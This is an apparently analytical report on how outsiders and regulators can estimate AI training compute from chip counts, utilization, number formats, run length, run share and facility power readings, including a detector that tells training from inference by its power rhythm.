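In 2022 Epoch AI recommended assuming 30% utilization for language models and 40% for other neural networks. The figures it relied on ranged from about 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. In its current guide, Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs. Erben and colleagues give a wider range, 20% to 60%.

Better software has probably raised utilization a little over time. In an analysis of why training compute has grown, Epoch AI found an increase of 1.1 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2, but only 22 models had figures. If the trend had continued from 30% in 2022, utilization would be about 44% in 2026. The values that developers have reported since 2023 don't follow any such line:

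| Model or test | Year | Chips | Utilization while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 2,048 A100s | 49% of 16-bit peak |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | 38% to 43% of BF16 peak |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 39% of BF16 peak |
| Models in *Deep Ignorance* | 2025 | 128 H100s | 56% of BF16 peak |
| Nvidia's speed test, BF16 | 2025 | 2,304 H100s | 54% of BF16 peak |
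| Nvidia's speed test, FP8 | 2025 | 2,304 H100s | 43% of FP8 peak |
| Beam, pre-training | 2026 | 6,144 chips | 18% of BF16 peak |

The two highest values come from a small cluster and from a 50-step training test on artificial data, so neither is a good guide to a commercial run on tens of thousands of chips. At the low end, Beam's mixture-of-experts design doesn't by itself explain its 18% utilization, because DeepSeek-V3 also sends each token to 8 of 256 experts and ran at twice that rate. DeepSeek's engineers had worked hard on communication between chips. Outsiders can't see how much effort a developer has made, so even if they knew both models' designs and the type of chip, they would have had trouble predicting which would run better.

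Published utilization figures are also subject to selection bias, because developers with low utilization have less reason to publish it. For a closed model about which nothing is known, an overall utilization of 20% to 50% seems more reasonable than the usual 30% to 50%, and a run dominated by reinforcement learning could be lower still.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta disclosed the size, training compute and chip-hours of its largest Llama 3.1 model, so the whole calculation can be checked against it. Training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the short formula, or 4.06 × 10^25 by the detailed count that includes attention. The lower figure corresponds to 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15.6 trillion tokens.

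The chip-hours come from Meta's description of the model, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces. Training took 30.84 million H100-hours. If the chips had run at their full BF16 speed all that time, they would have performed

$$30.84 \times 10^{6} \times 3{,}600 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \approx 1.10 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The operation count of 3.8 × 10^25 is 35% of this, which is lower than the 38% to 43% utilization that Meta reported for the time the run was active. The detailed count and lost training time explain most of the difference. The detailed count raises the figure to 37%, and if useful training took 90% of the time, a running utilization of 41% would also become 37% overall. The match is less exact than it looks, since Meta said only that the share of useful time was above 90%, and the chip-hours may include some training after the main run. Erben and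 colleagues cite an estimate that the frequent chip failures lowered utilization by only about 1%.

An outsider who knew the chip-hours and assumed 40% utilization would have estimated 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 16% above the short formula's result and 8% above the detailed count. The usual 40% assumption works well for a dense model that a competent company trained in BF16.

Nvidia's speed test uses a model with the same design as Meta's, also in BF16 on H100s, and the largest version of the test processes about 202 tokens per chip per second. At that speed, 15.6 trillion tokens would take 21 million chip-hours instead of 31 million. Meta could hardly have matched this, because the test involves no failures and uses software from a year later. But two companies could train the same model on the same chips, and one could have an electricity bill almost 50% higher than the other's.

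### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the operation count is

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

DeepSeek reports 2.788 million H800-hours. At the full BF16 speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, those hours would have yielded 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The run used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so utilization was 33%. At the full FP8 speed, the same hours would have yielded 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so utilization was 17%. Either percentage gives the correct total when multiplied by the chip time and the matching peak speed.

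The 2.788 million hours cover more than pre-training, while the 14.8 trillion tokens belong to pre-training alone. The hours include 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for later training. Using only the 2.664 million hours of pre-training raises utilization to 34.6% of the BF16 peak, exactly the value that follows from the speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day. DeepSeek also states that each trillion tokens required 180,000 hours, and 14.8 × 180,000 is 2,664,000. These exact matches suggest that DeepSeek multiplied its normal speed by the number of tokens, in which case the total leaves out any hours lost to failures. The omission may be small, since DeepSeek says that training was remarkably stable and that it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model.

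DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications in FP8 but kept attention, the router and some other sensitive parts in higher precision, so neither the 8-bit nor the 16-bit peak speed is exactly right for calculating utilization. If a tenth of the operations ran in 16 bits and the rest in 8, a chip always running at peak speed would average about 1,800 trillion FLOP/s. The 385 trillion FLOP/s that Zhao and colleagues report, which includes the necessary attention operations, would then be a utilization of 21%.

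Training in FP8 also slowed the chips in ways their peak speed doesn't reflect. Eight bits can represent only a narrow range of values, so DeepSeek's software divides the numbers into small groups and gives each group its own scaling factor. The H800 also adds up 8-bit products with only about 14 bits of precision, so the software has to regularly move the partial sums to slower but more precise processors. With these measures, the prediction error of DeepSeek's test models stayed within 0.25% of the error with BF16 training.

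Nvidia's speed test isolates the effect of number format by running the same model on the same 2,304 H100s in BF16 and FP8. Switching to FP8 raised the speed from 466,527 to 737,280 tokens a second. That is 1.58 times as fast, while the chips' peak speed doubles, so utilization fell from 54% to 43%. A developer that switches to 8 bits can therefore expect to perform around 1.6 times as many operations in the same time, and an outsider who doubles the peak speed in an estimate should also lower the assumed utilization by about a fifth.

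### When the format is unknown

Outsiders usually have no direct evidence of a closed model's number format. In 2022 Epoch AI advised assuming that a large company used the fastest suitable format, because it could afford engineers to make it work. At the time, this meant 16 bits. In 2025 Erben and colleagues still described 16 bits as the industry standard, "at least publicly", with 8 bits showing promise. Zhao and colleagues say that no large open model before DeepSeek-V3 had been trained in FP8. Now that Nvidia advertises 4-bit training speeds, the fastest suitable format could be 16, 8 or 4 bits.

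Compute estimates can be just as uncertain for small models. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, which was trained for one week on a single chip. Its developers didn't report the precision or whether they used the chip's special circuits for matrix multiplication, and these details could change the estimate by a factor of 4.

When several jobs in different number formats share the same chips, current tools can't measure each job's utilization separately. Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator then assume the smallest format in use and apply its peak speed to all the jobs. They acknowledge that this may overestimate the total, but consider this reasonable when the purpose is to find risky models.

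The size of the overestimate depends on how the chips' time is split between number formats. If chips spend half their time on 16-bit work and half on 8-bit work, at equal utilization, the rule gives a total one third too high. If 90% of the time goes to 16-bit work, the rule gives 1.8 times the true total. If the same Blackwell chips do both 16-bit and 4-bit work, the overestimate could approach a factor of 4.

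A regulator might be tempted to extend the rule to any run whose format is unknown. The two disclosed runs show what that would cost an outsider who had the correct chip-hours and assumed 40% utilization:

| Model | Operation count | Estimate with BF16 peak | Estimate with FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (trained in BF16) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (trained mostly in FP8) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 7.9 × 10^24 |

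Assuming the smallest format makes both estimates more than twice as high as the operation count. Assuming BF16 brings both within about 20%, even though that format is wrong for DeepSeek-V3. The errors in format and utilization happen to cancel for DeepSeek-V3 because its utilization was low for the format it used. These errors won't always cancel. In Nvidia's FP8 test, the chips ran at 86% of their BF16 peak, so an outsider who assumed BF16 and 40% utilization would have got less than half the true figure.

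The best single estimate and the safest upper limit therefore need different assumptions. To estimate a run's probable compute, an outsider can use the BF16 peak with a utilization of 35% to 40%, and allow for a total up to about twice as high in case the run used a faster format efficiently. To show that a developer could not have crossed a threshold, a regulator has to assume the run used the fastest format the chips support.

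That second calculation is becoming less useful as formats shrink, because an operation counts the same under the law whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues recommend keeping this rule, and Epoch AI's database also counts operations this way. At full speed, performing 10^26 FLOP in a year takes about 3,200 H100s in BF16, but only about 320 Blackwell chips or 91 Rubin chips in 4-bit training. The Rubin chips would fill little more than one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Chips run below full speed in practice, so the real numbers would be several times higher, but a regulator using chip counts to rule out small operators would still have to look at far smaller clusters than before.

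## Run length and the share of compute that goes into one model

Power, chip counts and spending cover everything that a site or company runs, while a legal threshold applies to one model. Estimating the compute for one model therefore requires the last two factors in the chain, the duration of the run and the run share. These two factors affect the estimate only through their product. At the same utilization, a run that uses half the chips for 90 days takes as much compute as one that uses a quarter of them for 180 days.

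Run length and the share of compute that goes into one model are the hardest factors for outsiders to observe. A developer can move 10,000 chips from one job to another by changing a schedule in software, with no change to the buildings or the rental bill. Epoch AI's estimates of each developer's capacity combine research, training and inference in a single number.

### How long training runs last

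The length of a training run is often easy to work out for open models. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, which is 54 days. Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million chip-hours would take 78 days on 16,384 chips, and Meta must have taken longer, because it used half as many chips for part of the run. Beam's pre-training took 22 days, and its main reinforcement learning run took another four weeks.

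Much less information is available about how long closed models were trained. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. It gives an 80% chance that the true length is within that range (the 10th to 90th percentiles).

Two to four months is a sensible assumption for a large run of unknown length. If the run falls in that range, an estimate of 85 days is wrong by at most a factor of 1.4, about the same as the error in a good chip count. The range may soon be too short, though. Training runs have become about 30% longer each year over the past decade, and if that continues, the largest will take around nine months by 2030.

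### An economic limit of about a year

In 2022 Epoch AI proposed an argument for why runs shouldn't get much longer than that. A developer who wants a model by a fixed date can start now with today's chips, or wait and do a shorter run with better ones. If the computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a rate g per year, a run that starts L years before the deadline yields compute in proportion to

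$$L\,e^{-gL}$$

The first L accounts for the extra time in a longer run, and the exponential accounts for its older chips. The product is largest when L = 1/g. A run longer than 1/g would produce less compute than one of length 1/g that started later and finished on the same day.

With g = 0.28 for hardware improvements alone, the limit is 43 months, which rules out very little. But growing budgets and better algorithms are also reasons to wait, and their growth rates add to g. Including all three lowers the limit to 5.4 months, and two intermediate versions of the calculation give nine to ten. A more recent growth rate gives a similar answer. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If the cluster available for one run also quadruples every year, g is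 ln 4, or 1.39, and the limit is just under nine months.

The limit has held up better than the reasoning behind it. In a set of 95 past runs, the longest took 4,320 hours, or six months, which exceeds the 5.4-month limit but none of the others. However, the developers used chips that were on average 2.5 years old, so they can hardly have been timing their runs to get the most compute per dollar, the way the argument assumes. New generations of chips arrive only every year or two, so waiting a few more weeks usually gains nothing. Developers also keep using their chips after a run ends, so buying them shortly before the deadline is less wasteful than the argument implies. In practice they seem to weigh improving the model further against the disadvantages of releasing it late. Epoch AI still expects a limit of roughly a year to hold as long as hardware and algorithms improve at their recent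 pace.

I think a regulator can rely on this argument for ordinary companies but not for an operator trying to avoid attention. It assumes the developer is in a hurry, and an operator with a small hidden cluster could run it for longer. With two years instead of one, the operator would need only about 1,600 H100s at full 16-bit speed to reach 10^26 FLOP, though the finished model would be out of date compared with those of companies that hadn't waited.

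### Blurred start and end dates

Estimating compute from run length assumes that a run has clear start and end dates. Before the final run, developers do "derisking" runs to test whether a design works well enough to justify the cost. Epoch AI leaves these out of its estimates for final runs. After the final run, the developer often continues training the same model to produce updates.

OpenAI used GPT-4o, for example, as the basis for an image generator, a search product and an agent that operates a computer. Epoch AI also presumes that the reasoning models o1 and o3 started from GPT-4o, and their smaller versions from GPT-4o mini. It assigns each reasoning model additional compute equal to between 1% and 30% of its base model's, and each of the other updates between 1% and 100% of GPT-4o's. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and an update at the top of its range would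 double the total, so the compute behind one of GPT-4o's descendants could be between about 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The legal total would also depend on which stages the law counts.

An outsider who saw that a cluster was heavily used for nine months would have trouble telling a nine-month run from a three-month run followed by two updates and the start of a new model. Release dates help only a little. Epoch AI assumes that models come out about a quarter after the developer paid for the computing, and calls this a "rough heuristic".

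### Where OpenAI's compute went in 2024

OpenAI's spending in 2024 gives the most detailed picture of how a leading developer divides its compute. According to press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors, it spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research, one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which puts research compute in 2024 at $2 billion. Outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D).

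It then estimated what the final runs of OpenAI's new models would have cost at ordinary cloud prices. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the total at about $500 million:

| Use of compute | Spending in 2024 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| All other R&D | $4.5 billion | 66% |
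| Inference for users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The $4.5 billion paid for running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data, testing ideas for the next final run, and training models that OpenAI never released. An unreleased model could have used more compute than a released one, but here it would count as other R&D.

Most of the $500 million is for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's 80% ranges are 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the middle of each range, on a scale of ratios, gives

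$$63{,}000 \times 122 \times 24 \times \$2.12 \approx \$390\ \text{million}$$

The other inputs are often much less certain. The estimate for the video model Sora Turbo ranges from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. Models like this one matter less to the total because they were probably much smaller than GPT-4.5. The spending figures are also uncertain because the documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a forecast.

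A model's share of a company's annual compute spending can be much smaller than its share of the company's chips during training. GPT-4.5's $390 million is about 6% of OpenAI's compute spending for the year, but the run lasted only about four months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 384,000 at the end of 2024. With steady growth, it would have had roughly 200,000 in July 2024, in the middle of the run. A cluster of 63,000 H100s is about 30% of that, or 20% to 50% given the range for the cluster's size. Estimating training compute from power requires this larger share. Multiplying OpenAI's capacity by four months and then by 6% would give about a fifth of GPT-4.5's compute.

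### Other developers and later years

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on R&D computing when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their published models:

| Developer and period | R&D compute spending | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
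| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final runs took less than a quarter of the spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, although OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others. MiniMax's higher share depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This figure is a little too low because the total still includes R&D spending on video. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending covers outside computing services but not the hardware it owns.

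A developer that can learn from others' successes should need fewer experiments, so companies behind the frontier might put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. Because the estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, an outsider can't do much better than assume that final runs take between 5% and 25% of a year's R&D spending.

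These are also shares of spending, and shares of FLOP may be higher, because chips that run experiments spend more time idle due to failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. If a final run takes 10% of the chip time and everything else achieves half its utilization, the final run performs 18% of the operations. The chain uses the final run's utilization, so the run share has to be a share of chip time. An estimate that starts from the total number of operations a company performed needs the share of operations instead.

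The run share might still be usable if it stayed constant, and until early 2025 there was some reason to think it did. OpenAI's computing capacity was growing about fourfold a year, and the training compute of the largest language models was growing at roughly four to five times a year. OpenAI's R&D compute spending then rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. With a constant share, the largest run would have grown too, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's.

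AI systems that help with research could push the share down further. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

$$\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{R\&D compute}^{0.45}$$

If AI does the equivalent of quadrupling the number of researchers, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. To make it four times as fast, the company also has to quadruple the compute researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli argues that this gives a developer a strong incentive to expand R&D compute in step with the help it gets from AI. If developers do so, final training runs will make up a smaller share of total compute unless the compute used for them grows as quickly.

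Anthropic's split is less well documented. Epoch AI reports that most of its compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. Inference's share can be roughly estimated from sales through other companies' clouds, which brought in 20% to 25% of the revenue from running Anthropic's models and used about 10% of its compute. If compute is proportional to revenue, inference for all users took 40% to 50% of its compute. That share probably grew in 2026, unless the models became much cheaper to run or Anthropic charged much more for them. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, while its compute spending reportedly only doubled between the first and second quarters.

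### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how it divides its own compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation as one of three measurements, along with the share of its R&D done by AI systems and how well people oversee AI agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as including it because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". That is a fair description of total compute, but how a company divides it is much harder to verify from outside.

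From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Safety's share of the R&D that AI systems themselves carried out over the same period was about 12%. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because it did not count work that improves both safety and capabilities as safety research, and it left out the compute for safety classifiers, which screen its models' inputs and outputs.

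The two percentages also limit how much compute AI-driven work could have used. Safety research done by AI can't use more compute than all safety research, so if the definitions match, 12% of the AI-driven compute is at most 6% of all R&D compute. AI-driven work therefore used no more than about half of the total. At least about half went to everything else, including any training runs under way.

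These figures don't help estimate a model's training compute, because they don't give the share used by any one training run or show how Anthropic's compute was split between R&D and serving customers. They also cover only a single week, and the percentages could change considerably from one week to the next if a large run ended, even if the company's priorities stayed the same. Another figure from the same publication, that Claude "leads" about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, is based on a sample of tasks and can't be read as a share of compute.

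Anthropic could easily publish more, since any developer knows which jobs its chips are running. It has said that it will give outside evaluators access to internal data and let them monitor metrics like these. It is less clear whether the public would see the results. The evaluation group METR got extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

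### The same fleet with three run shares

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and an outsider knows that number exactly. The outsider also knows that a run lasted 90 days, used BF16 and achieved 40% utilization. With every chip on the run, its training compute would be

$$100{,}000 \times (989 \times 10^{12}) \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \times 0.40 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The run share then decides which thresholds the model crosses:

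| Run share | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 25% | 7.7 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 80% | 2.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

All of these shares are plausible. A company that serves many users might give 5% of its chips to a mid-sized model, 25% is close to the estimate for GPT-4.5, and 80% would be natural for a new cluster built for one big run. The largest result is 16 times the smallest. By comparison, the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 is less than twice the bottom.

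The run share matters less for judging whether a company with a much larger fleet can train a model above 10^26 FLOP. Under the same assumptions, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days with a run share of 1.9%. A regulator could be fairly confident that a company of this size can routinely train models above that level. But the regulator couldn't tell from the size of the fleet which models those were, and a company like OpenAI releases many models of very different sizes.

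### One large site or several

The range narrows when one of a company's sites is much larger than the others and a run has to fit inside it. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 relies on this. It starts from the Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, rather than a guessed share of OpenAI's whole fleet. Using satellite images and an outside estimate of the site, Epoch put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a 2.5-fold range. This method only works if someone knows where the model was trained.

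A site's capacity limits the size of a training run inside it but is little help in estimating the run's minimum size, because the owner can use part of the site for experiments or customers. The minimum is easier to guess when a site has just opened and its owner has announced that it is for training. Even then, plans can change, as they did when xAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

The upper limit is more useful when a company's chips are concentrated in one place. At the end of 2025, xAI had around 550,000 H100-equivalents in its two Colossus data centres in Memphis and perhaps 600,000 to 700,000 in total. If an outsider wrongly assumed that a run used only the Memphis chips, the true limit would be at most 1.3 times the outsider's estimate. Anthropic had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at its Indiana campus but an estimated 1.19 million overall, so the same mistake would make the estimate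 too low by a factor of 2.5.

A company can split a training run between distant sites if the connection between them is fast enough. Suppose two sites each held a full copy of a model the size of Beam, with 501 billion parameters, and trained it on different parts of each batch. After every training step, each site would have to send the other its adjustments to the weights, which come to about a trillion bytes at 16 bits per parameter. If a step takes 20 seconds, as it did for DeepSeek-V3, the sites need a connection of at least 400 gigabits a second in each direction. Fibre-optic links between large data centres can carry that much, but the exchange would slow training unless the chips could keep computing during it.

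Reinforcement learning is even easier to divide between sites. The chips that generate attempts need updated parameters from time to time and send back mostly text, so they can be far from the chips that do the updating. If a developer split the two groups between two sites in the same proportions as in Beam's main run, an inspector at the updating site would find only 16% to 20% of the chips. The other site would be running inference, so it could pass for one that serves customers, even if the inspector had a meter that can distinguish training from inference.

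The sites used for a run can also belong to different providers. By 2026 Anthropic was renting compute from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX. If it divided a run among them, each provider would have records of only part of the training compute, and every part could be below a threshold that the whole run exceeded.

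## Telling training from inference by its power draw

A site's average power roughly indicates how many chips it can run, and second-to-second changes in power can show what those chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips raise and lower their power together, often about once a second, while serving users has no fixed rhythm. An inspector with a fast enough meter could tell when a site is training, which would help estimate run length and run share, the two factors hardest to observe from outside.

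### Where the rhythm comes from

In each step of pre-training, the chips first run the forward and backward passes at close to full power. Then they combine the adjustments they calculated, and many of their processors wait while data moves between chips. Because the chips wait for one another, the whole cluster moves between these two phases together.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, includes power readings from a large job on H100 servers. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, so each cycle lasted between a third of a second and five seconds. The paper also reports that the power of a single data centre can swing by tens of megawatts. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for training clusters, reports that an H100's power falls by about 80% when it stops computing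 to communicate. A cluster drawing 35 megawatts might therefore drop to 7.

Inference has no such coordination. Requests arrive at random times and vary in length, and the software adds and removes them at every step. If the power draw of 10,000 chips rises and falls together, the total swing is 10,000 times that of one chip. If each chip's draw fluctuates independently, most of the swings cancel, and the total typically varies only about 100 (the square root of 10,000) times as much as one chip's. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) also reports that inference doesn't create electrical patterns like those of training.

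### Following a drifting rhythm

Power readings from whole facilities are mostly proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues tested their training detector on simulated ones. They took the training part of the simulation from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). In it, training alternates between computing and communication in cycles of roughly 0.7 to 2 seconds. Computing takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during communication.

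In the simulated facility, one large training run accounts for 90% of the peak computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In the comparison case, Kimpson and colleagues replaced the large run with inference and kept the small jobs. The detector therefore has to detect a dominant run when the background already contains some weak training rhythms.

The rhythm of a real run also drifts, because an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow every step for seconds or hours. A simple test for one strong frequency detected 98% of the simulated runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% when the frequency typically drifted by 0.1 hertz and 23% when it typically drifted by 0.4 hertz.

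Kimpson and colleagues instead adapted a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow faint, drifting signals. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then searches for the path through the frames with the best score:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\text{paths}}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n} L_j - \lambda\sum_{j=2}^{n} d_j\right]$$

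Here n is the number of frames, and L_j is the logarithm of how strong the chosen frequency is in frame j compared with the median frequency. d_j is how far the path moves from the previous frame, in steps of 0.0625 hertz, and λ, set to 1, is the penalty per step. A real rhythm produces a strong, smooth path. Inference also produces strong frequencies by chance, but they jump from frame to frame, so a path that follows them accumulates penalties.

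The detector signals training when V exceeds about 0.91, a threshold that only 1% of the simulated inference windows exceed. It detected every training run when the rhythm wandered by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96% of them at 1.5 hertz. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that no detector could have done more than 4 percentage points better.

A 1% false-alarm rate is too high to justify acting on a single window. With 288 five-minute windows a day, a site that only ran inference would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues tested a rule that combines a whole day's windows, and it raised a false alarm on only 3 of 2,000 simulated days.

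The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the high and low phases largely cancel, and detection falls to about a third. Utilities usually compare planned and actual power use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, so their ordinary records are too coarse. Someone has to install a suitable meter at the site, so analysts who work from public information can't use the method.

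A determined operator can make training harder to detect, but at a cost.

### Measurements closer to the chip

Kimpson and colleagues cite two studies that used real chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed.

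| Where the readings come from | Readings per second | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility's power supply | 2 or more | Simulated | At least 96% of training detected, 1% false alarms |
| Power cables of one chip | 10 million | 930 recordings | 97% of recordings classified correctly |
| Sensors built into the chip | 1 | 1,404 runs | 98.2% classified correctly, 3.1% false alarms |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. The probe study sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, while the on-chip study only separated training from everything else. More importantly, a single chip has no other chips to wait for, so its power draw lacks most of the signal seen at the facility level. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training rhythm changed the power draw of one busy A100 by only about 0.4%.

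Gargiulo and Kulp relied mainly on a different clue, a brief dip in power at the end of each training step that inference doesn't have. The dip occurs because the chip is updating the model's parameters, which moves a lot of data but takes little arithmetic. They made five-second recordings of 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, during inference and three kinds of training. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. The 97% figure is for models the classifier was not trained on. Keeping only one reading in 256 hardly changed the result, so the very fast probe was unnecessary.

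The on-chip study covered more hardware, with nine types of Nvidia chip ranging from a laptop GPU to the B200. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on eight types and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99% of the time. But an inspector would need assurance that the operator hadn't altered the readings.

Kimpson took another approach, using a probe on an H200 and a detector that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. In a test, it caught all 188 episodes of training placed in the middle of inference, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The median delay was 3 seconds, and there was one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If the detector performed similarly in practice, the start and end of a run would no longer be a significant source of error. But the inspector first needs recordings of all the permitted work. When Kimpson left out recordings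 of the idle chip, the alarm was on for nearly all the time the chip was idle.

### What could go wrong at a real site

The facility-level result has the weakest evidence. The parameters for training come from published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and haven't checked it against real readings. They made the simulated inference noisy to make the test harder, but the alarm threshold still depends on that model, so an inspector would have to reset the threshold using readings from the real site.

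The detector also searches only for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, and some of the largest training runs have much longer steps. DeepSeek-V3's steps took 19.9 seconds. Llama 3.1 405B's took about six seconds, judging from its batch size, number of chips and utilization. The chips process each batch in smaller pieces, which may produce shorter cycles within each step, but nobody has shown that the detector would find them. An inspector could search for longer cycles by using longer frames.

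Even a correct detection shows only that the site's work repeats on a regular schedule. A scientific program that runs the same calculation repeatedly could trigger an alarm, and so could a language model processing a large collection of documents in equal batches. Sometimes the rhythm comes from the hardware. An A100's power controller produced one at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz, inside the range that the detector searches.

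Reinforcement learning creates the opposite problem. Most of its chips may be generating text, so I expect the detector to miss much of this work, or to pick up only the smaller group of chips that updates the parameters.

Grid operators want the rhythm to disappear, which may be the most serious practical difficulty. In May 2026 NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, issued its highest level of alert about computing loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) cites "significant oscillations that occur in seconds". Choukse and colleagues give 0.1 to 20 hertz as an example of the range in which a utility may limit fluctuations, which includes every frequency the detector searches.

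Data centre owners have their own reasons to smooth their power draw. *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site developed cracks and that the site installed batteries to reduce the strain. A battery can charge while the chips communicate and discharge while they compute, so a meter on the grid side records a nearly constant load. The design in *EasyRider* stretches millisecond changes in power to thirty seconds or more.

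Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate a battery large enough to remove the rhythm entirely. They point out that a meter between the battery and the chips would still detect it. So would a meter on the battery, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the server racks, though, the inspector needs many meters instead of one.

Some smoothing also distorts estimates based on energy. Nvidia's GB200 has a setting that stops its power from falling below a chosen level. When Choukse and colleagues simulated this setting on their data from real training, with the minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power, energy use rose by 10.5%. An outsider who didn't know about the setting would attribute the extra energy to training.

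### What detection adds to a compute estimate

If the site with 100,000 H100s trained for 60 days out of 90 and ran inference for the rest, the detector would flag between 58 and 60 days' worth of windows as training, given the error rates from the simulations. At 40% utilization in BF16, the site could perform 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 60 days, compared with 3.1 × 10^26 in 90. Without the meter, an outsider would have to use the larger figure as the upper limit on training compute.

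The detector is much less useful for estimating a run's share of peak power. In the simulations, it caught every run even when that share was only 20%. If an alarm could mean any share from 20% to 90%, the 60 days of training took between 4.1 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is in the middle of that range.

A bigger training run causes a bigger power swing, but to estimate the run's size from the swing, the inspector would need to know how far each chip's power falls in the communication phase. A swing of 10 megawatts could come from a run drawing 12.5 megawatts if power falls by 80%, or 33 megawatts if it falls by 30%.

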